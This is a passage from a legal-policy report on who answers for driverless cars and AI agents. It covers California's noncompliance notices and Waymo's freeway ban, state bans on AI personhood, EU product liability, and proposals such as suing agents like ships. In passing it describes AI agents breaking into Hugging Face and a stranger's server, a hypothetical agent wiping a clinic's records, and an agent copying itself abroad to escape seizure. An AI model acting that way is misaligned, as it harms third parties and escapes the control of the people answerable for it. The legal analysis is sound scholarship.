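A determined prosecutor might have argued that Waymo was the driver, because the Vehicle Code's definition of "person" includes corporations and Waymo's software was in control. Since 2012, the code has also defined the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". This definition looked even more promising, but it applies only within the code's division on autonomous vehicles, and the rules on U-turns are in a different one. It is also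 ambiguous, because a passenger who taps a button to start the ride arguably causes the technology to engage.

The gap therefore came from the code's wording and procedure, not from doubt about which company operated the car. Parking tickets didn't have this problem, because the registered owner is liable for them no matter who parked. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's fines in San Francisco since January 2025 had reached nearly $1 million.

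### California's notice of noncompliance

California had passed a law on the problem a year before the San Bruno stop, but the part about traffic violations could not take effect until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had written rules. An earlier version of the bill, AB 1777, would have sent manufacturers to traffic court. Writing for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, Jasperson (2024) objected that traffic penalties are "designed for individuals". A driver who ignores a ticket can lose their licence or part of their wages, but a manufacturer has no driver's licence or wages to lose. The council also thought traffic courts were a slow way to tell a company that its cars were malfunctioning. It dropped its opposition when legislators took the courts out of the bill.

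The final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) allows police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The notice states the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. It goes to the manufacturer, which can be a company that installs driving technology in somebody else's car, so Waymo is the manufacturer of the Jaguars it converts. The Act doesn't specify who was driving, which is no longer necessary because the notice goes to the manufacturer.

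According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who makes a traffic stop can leave a notice of noncompliance with the car's registration and insurance papers or hand it to a manufacturer's representative who comes to the scene. Otherwise, the police send it to the manufacturer's address. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

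A notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. The trade magazine Land Line reported criticism that the Act did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV has since said that it will investigate and decide whether the company must fix anything, and that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot do so.

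Waymo will probably pay nothing for a single illegal U-turn that would get a human driver fined. An ordinary traffic fine would hardly affect a company of Waymo's size, so the difference is less unfair than it looks. The same software drives the whole fleet, so a fault can recur in thousands of cars until somebody corrects it, and the threat to its permit gives Waymo a strong reason to correct it.

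### The first months

Police could use the notices from 1 July 2026. The DMV took its most forceful action since then on 11 November, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or stop traffic. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May.

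California's freeway ban affected Waymo far more than a traffic court could have. The company stopped its freeway rides in every market, although the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). To return to California's freeways, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By the end of November, Waymo had also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

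It is unclear whether the new notices contributed to the ban. The DMV's stated reasons were the incidents themselves and the failure of its earlier restrictions. The rules it adopted in April let it limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's power over a company comes from the permit, and a notice mainly alerts the DMV to violations it might otherwise miss.

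Legislators have since allowed local authorities, from 2028, to impose fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### Other ways to name somebody

Other places have chosen different people to hold responsible:

| Place | Who answers for a traffic violation | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
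| California | The manufacturer | A DMV investigation and limits on the permit |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system, as "operator" | A traffic ticket |
| Arizona | The company behind the car, although the system counts as the operator | A traffic ticket |
| Great Britain | The "authorised self-driving entity", or a licensed operator | Fines, orders or loss of authorisation |

A 2017 Texas statute makes the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged, whether or not the owner is in the car. This works well for Waymo, which owns both the cars and the software. It would be harder to apply to a family that buys a self-driving car but only licenses its software from the maker. If the family counts as the system's owner, it would get the ticket for an illegal turn it could not have prevented. The definition applies "solely" to compliance with traffic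 and motor vehicle laws, so it does not determine who pays for a crash.

Arizona's approach is closer to NHTSA's, because it treats the driving system itself as the operator. That alone would leave nobody to fine, so the state also lets police cite the company. In June 2024 a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo car that had driven into the oncoming lane but, according to the dispatch record, was "unable to issue citation to computer". The officer could legally cite the company but had no easy way to hand it a ticket at the roadside. California's instruction to leave the notice with the registration papers addresses this problem.

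Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which follows recommendations by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, goes furthest. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and designate an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer. That company must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and it is responsible for how the car drives itself. If nobody in the car could take over, the journey also needs a licensed operator.

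A person who could take over the driving is the "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but must take control when the car properly requests it. If the car does something that would be an offence by a human driver, the Act treats it as a traffic infraction, so no court has to decide what the car intended. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

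In Britain, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay people hurt by an insured car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. In California, a victim generally has to prove negligence or a product defect, although AB 316 prevents the company from arguing in its defence that the car acted autonomously.

### What AI agents on the internet lack

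These solutions depend on arrangements that predate the definitions, such as vehicle registration. A police officer can look up a driverless car's owner from its number plate. AI agents carry no such identification unless their makers choose to provide it, and Perplexity chose not to identify its Assistant to Amazon. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own testing. A statutory definition of an agent's "operator" does not help a victim who cannot find out whose agent it was.

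California also requires a company to get DMV approval before it deploys a driverless car, and the company must certify in its application that it has $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. The bakery whose AI agent got into a stranger's server did not have to insure against the damage. It also needed no permit to switch the agent on, so no regulator can threaten to take one away. A legislature could require permits for the largest developers, but it could hardly enforce a permit requirement against everyone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.

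Waymo designs the driving system, runs the fleet and watches its cars remotely. California requires a remote human operator to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and to be able to immobilise the car or have it moved. Different companies do these jobs for the bakery's agent. The bakery can switch the agent off but relies on the developer to repair the model, and the developer may not know what the bakery asked for. Legislators could still make one of them answerable, as Texas did with the owner of the driving system, but that company would have controlled only part of what went wrong.

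Traffic law is also easier to adapt because an illegal U-turn is illegal whatever the driver was thinking. California could therefore make a company answer for one without deciding what the company or the car knew. Hacking law, by contrast, requires intent. Even if a statute made the bakery the "operator" of its agent, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the bakery meant to break in, unless the legislature also changed the offence.

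The closest equivalent to the car permit is the license that some industries already require of the businesses agents act through. A customer's trading agent needs a broker to reach the stock market, and regulators can require the broker to identify the customer, limit the orders and cut off an agent that misbehaves. An agent that browses the web or sends e-mail usually doesn't go through such a business.

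## Laws and proposals on AI legal personhood

No court in the cases so far has treated software as a legal person. Since 2022, at least four US states have excluded AI from personhood by statute, and legislators elsewhere have tried to do the same. Most of these laws do not specify who answers for an AI system.

### Four state laws

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to legislate against legal personhood for AI. The bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). AI was often a side issue in such legislation. A Washington State bill responded to a local vote that gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and it listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without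 an Exit* (2026).

The operative words come from the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), the official summary of Tennessee's law in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), and a pending Ohio bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*:

| State | Words about AI | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
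| Idaho (2022) | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Nobody named |
| North Dakota (2023) | "Person" does "not include" AI | Nobody named |
| Utah (2024) | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Nobody named |
| Tennessee (2026) | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" | Nobody named |
| Ohio (bill) | No AI system may have "the status of person or any form of legal personhood" | The "owner or user", and sometimes the developer |

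North Dakota and Tennessee changed only their general definitions of "person", so their laws set a default for interpreting other laws. Liebman notes that North Dakota's original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations. Legislators removed that part, which would have excluded the companies that answer for AI systems.

Utah's prohibition binds courts, agencies, local councils and the legislature itself, although a later legislature can repeal it. Its sponsor told a committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". But the text defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of any other person, so companies keep their legal personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

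These laws change little for anyone harmed by an AI agent, because courts had already refused to treat programs as persons. Under Idaho's law, the owner of the server that the bakery's agent damaged could not sue the agent, but the law does not settle whether the bakery is liable. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws has an expiry date or requires legislators to reconsider it as the science develops. This omission matters more for the moral status of AI than for liability, because a legislature can make companies pay for harm whether or not AI systems are legal persons.

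### Ohio's attempt to name who answers

Under Ohio's House Bill 469, harm from an AI system would be "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". A developer or manufacturer could also be liable if a defect in the system caused the harm. Representative Claggett, who introduced the bill, wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States.

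It is unclear whether an owner must have been careless to be liable. The main provision does not mention fault, which suggests strict liability. But under the next section of the bill, a failure to supervise an AI system "may constitute negligence", which would hardly matter if owners were liable anyway. The bill also defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over the system. Developers therefore seem to be owners too, which undercuts the separate, narrower rule for developers.

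The bill prohibits AI systems from owning property and attributes any assets they generate or manage to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. It also protects parent companies and other controlling parties from liability unless the victim can show, for example, that they deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Another clause bars anyone from using corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm, and a court would have to reconcile these two provisions.

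The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that a similar bill passed Oklahoma's House by 94 votes to 2 but stalled in the Senate. Another, the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, won unanimous committee approval but died when the legislature adjourned in May, according to Ungovr, which tracks legislation.

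In September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would prevent AI from counting as a person or shielding anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Excluding AI from the definition of "person" would not achieve the second aim. After the Hugging Face break-in, the obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI was that no human had intended the break-in.

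### The European route

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they caused. The Commission did not act on the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI. EU lawmakers have since focused on the companies behind the technology.

The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software supplied after 9 December 2026, treats the software's developer as a manufacturer. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer.

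Blycha and colleagues point out that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. A developer will therefore find it harder to avoid liability by blaming behaviour that an AI agent learned after release.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the teacher whose agent bought 100 chairs. It also excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

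The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against careless users of AI agents therefore still depend mainly on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

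Some US legislators are taking the product route too. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that a New Jersey bill of October 2026 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The duty Giella describes is to users, so the bill would not obviously help a stranger harmed by someone else's agent.

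### An agent without an owner

Product liability works less well when the maker has disappeared. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner's death.

Suppose a programmer sets up such an agent to sell translations online. Two friends pay for the first servers, and in return the agent sends them most of its profits. The programmer then vanishes. Over the next three years the agent pays the friends $500,000 and keeps $40,000 in cryptocurrency for its bills. While looking for customers, it breaks into a dental clinic's computers and wipes the records, which costs the clinic $200,000.

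Under present law, the agent probably still belongs to the programmer or, if the programmer is dead, to the heirs. The clinic could sue the programmer for negligence, ask the court to allow notice by online message, as in the Ooki DAO case, and win by default. But a judgment is worth little if nobody knows the key to the cryptocurrency. The friends are more promising defendants. If they and the programmer ran a business together as co-owners, they may be partners and liable for the full $200,000. If they only lent money in return for a share of the profits, they probably owe nothing.

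Ohio's bill would make the programmer an "owner" because they created the agent, and would attribute the $40,000 to them. The bill does not clearly cover friends who received money but had no authority over the agent.

### Attributing intent without status

Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who had earlier explored legal personhood for AI, now call it "a blunt instrument". *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Gervais and Nay's white paper on the "phantom agent". They argue that attribution can work without legal status. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute that intent to corporations, which have no minds.

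They propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far the system departed from what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it operates, and whether vulnerable people use it

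The court could then attribute the conduct through the AI to a developer, integrator, deployer or user, rather than to the AI itself.

The first factor can weaken the case against the human who would have to pay, because the further an agent strays from its instructions, the more the conduct looks like its own and the less likely it is that any human intended it. A civil court might still make a company pay because it profited from the risk, but that is a reason for strict liability, and calling it intent obscures the court's choice to impose liability without fault. Mukherjee and Chang use similar features as evidence of what people chose, treating an agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for human intent and its safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took.

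In the clinic's case, the agent broke through a security barrier to reach its goal, so a court could call the break-in intentional and attribute it to the programmer. The clinic might then have a claim under a hacking statute as well as a negligence claim, but both would be against the same missing programmer, with the same $40,000 available. The friends would be liable only if paying for the servers made them deployers. The proposal does not protect them, though, because it gives the agent no legal status that anyone could use to avoid liability.

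### Duties without rights

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls for developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, but notes that the law imposes duties only on persons, so strictly speaking an AI agent has no law to break. It proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that AI agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their status.

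A simpler approach is to ask whether the agent's act would have been illegal if a human had done it, as California and New York already do in their laws on the most capable models. The Institute prefers giving agents real duties because they may do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, which makes the comparison strained. Legislators may also want rules that apply only to AI. Real duties would also remove one obstacle to vicarious liability, because software that owes a duty could commit a wrong.

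An obvious objection is that a duty means little to an AI agent that owns nothing and cannot go to prison. The Institute can reply that the duty gives developers a standard to build to and lets courts hold a human responsible when an agent breaches it. That reply is fair as long as there is a human to hold responsible, but a legislature could get much the same result by making whoever runs an agent directly liable for its conduct.

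An AI with legal duties but no rights might still be a legal person. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights *or* duties is one. Utah's ban refers to "rights and obligations", so a court there would have to decide whether obligations alone trigger it.

The clinic could hold the programmer vicariously liable without proving carelessness. It could also hold the friends liable if they count as the agent's principals, which would be a real improvement. The agent would own nothing, so the $40,000 would still be the programmer's. The people behind the agent would be shielded from liability only if courts began to treat the agent as the sole wrongdoer. The Institute does not propose this, and AB 316 would prevent it in many Californian cases.

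### Suing an agent like a ship

Leibo and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that lawmakers can grant or impose separately. An AI agent could, for instance, be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. They draw on maritime law to deal with agents whose owners nobody can identify. A court can arrest a ship that has caused damage and, if the owner does not appear and pay, sell it to compensate the victim. A court could similarly give judgment against an AI agent, seize its operating funds and "arrest" its core software. The agent would need a stable legal identity, perhaps through registration or a cryptographic address.

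*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains suits against objects differently. Naming the object as the defendant lets a court decide what happens to property whose owner is absent or unknown. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, nobody thought the wine was responsible for anything. If that explanation is right, a legislature could let victims claim against an agent's funds without giving the agent any kind of personhood.

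Seizing the funds may be difficult either way. Unlike a ship, which must eventually enter a port and cannot copy itself, an agent could move its money or start a copy of itself on a foreign server before the court's order arrived. The court would therefore need help from the hosting company or the cryptocurrency exchange.

This proposal suits the clinic's case best, because the clinic could sue without finding the programmer. It could recover up to $40,000 and have the agent shut down. The clinic would still be $160,000 short, and the friends would keep the $500,000 unless another rule applied to them. People who profit from an agent would also have a reason to stay hidden.

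Under American shipping law, shipowners who did not know of the fault that caused an accident can often limit their liability to what the ship is worth afterwards, which may be almost nothing if it sank. If legislators extended both this rule and the power to arrest ships to AI agents, even friends who would otherwise be liable as partners might owe no more than the agent's remaining assets.

### A company that follows an algorithm

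The law professor Shawn Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that US company statutes already let an algorithm direct a legal person. In his arrangement, a founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) whose operating agreement commits it to do whatever a program decides. The founder then leaves, and the company continues without members. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change.

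A court could well refuse to read the statute that way, because an operating agreement is normally a contract among a company's members, and it is odd to let one govern a company that has none. But two people can own an LLC and agree to follow a program's decisions, which lets an algorithm direct the company without any unusual reading of the law.

The bans on AI personhood do not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey arguing that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of corporations that AI operates. The more natural reading is that the company is the legal person and the AI remains its tool. Ohio's bill would more directly limit this by voiding the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role". But the law of the state where a company was formed usually governs its management, so a founder could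 avoid Ohio's rule by forming the company in another state.

If the translation business had been an LLC with the two friends as members, the clinic would sue the LLC, which has $40,000. The friends would not be personally liable unless the payments to them had left the company unable to pay its debts, or a court set aside its separate legal status because they had abused it. Of the four proposals, this one gives the most protection to the people who profited, and it is the only one that requires no new law.

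Limited liability could protect owners even more if AI entities become common. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes Claudio Zucca's argument that owners can divide a business among many AI entities, each with very little money, because the entities cost almost nothing to create. If the friends split the translation business into 100 companies with $400 each, the clinic might recover only $400. Zucca argues that requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital would not help much. Pooling the risk is also difficult because many entities may run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

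In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose AI personhood and recommend registration and control by natural persons. Blycha and colleagues would similarly register every agent to an identified legal person. Registration would have identified the programmer to the clinic, but it would not have ensured that the programmer could be found or could pay. A legislature could also require a deposit or insurance, and let victims recover any shortfall from those who took the agent's profits, up to the amount each received. The clinic could then collect its remaining $160,000 from the friends.
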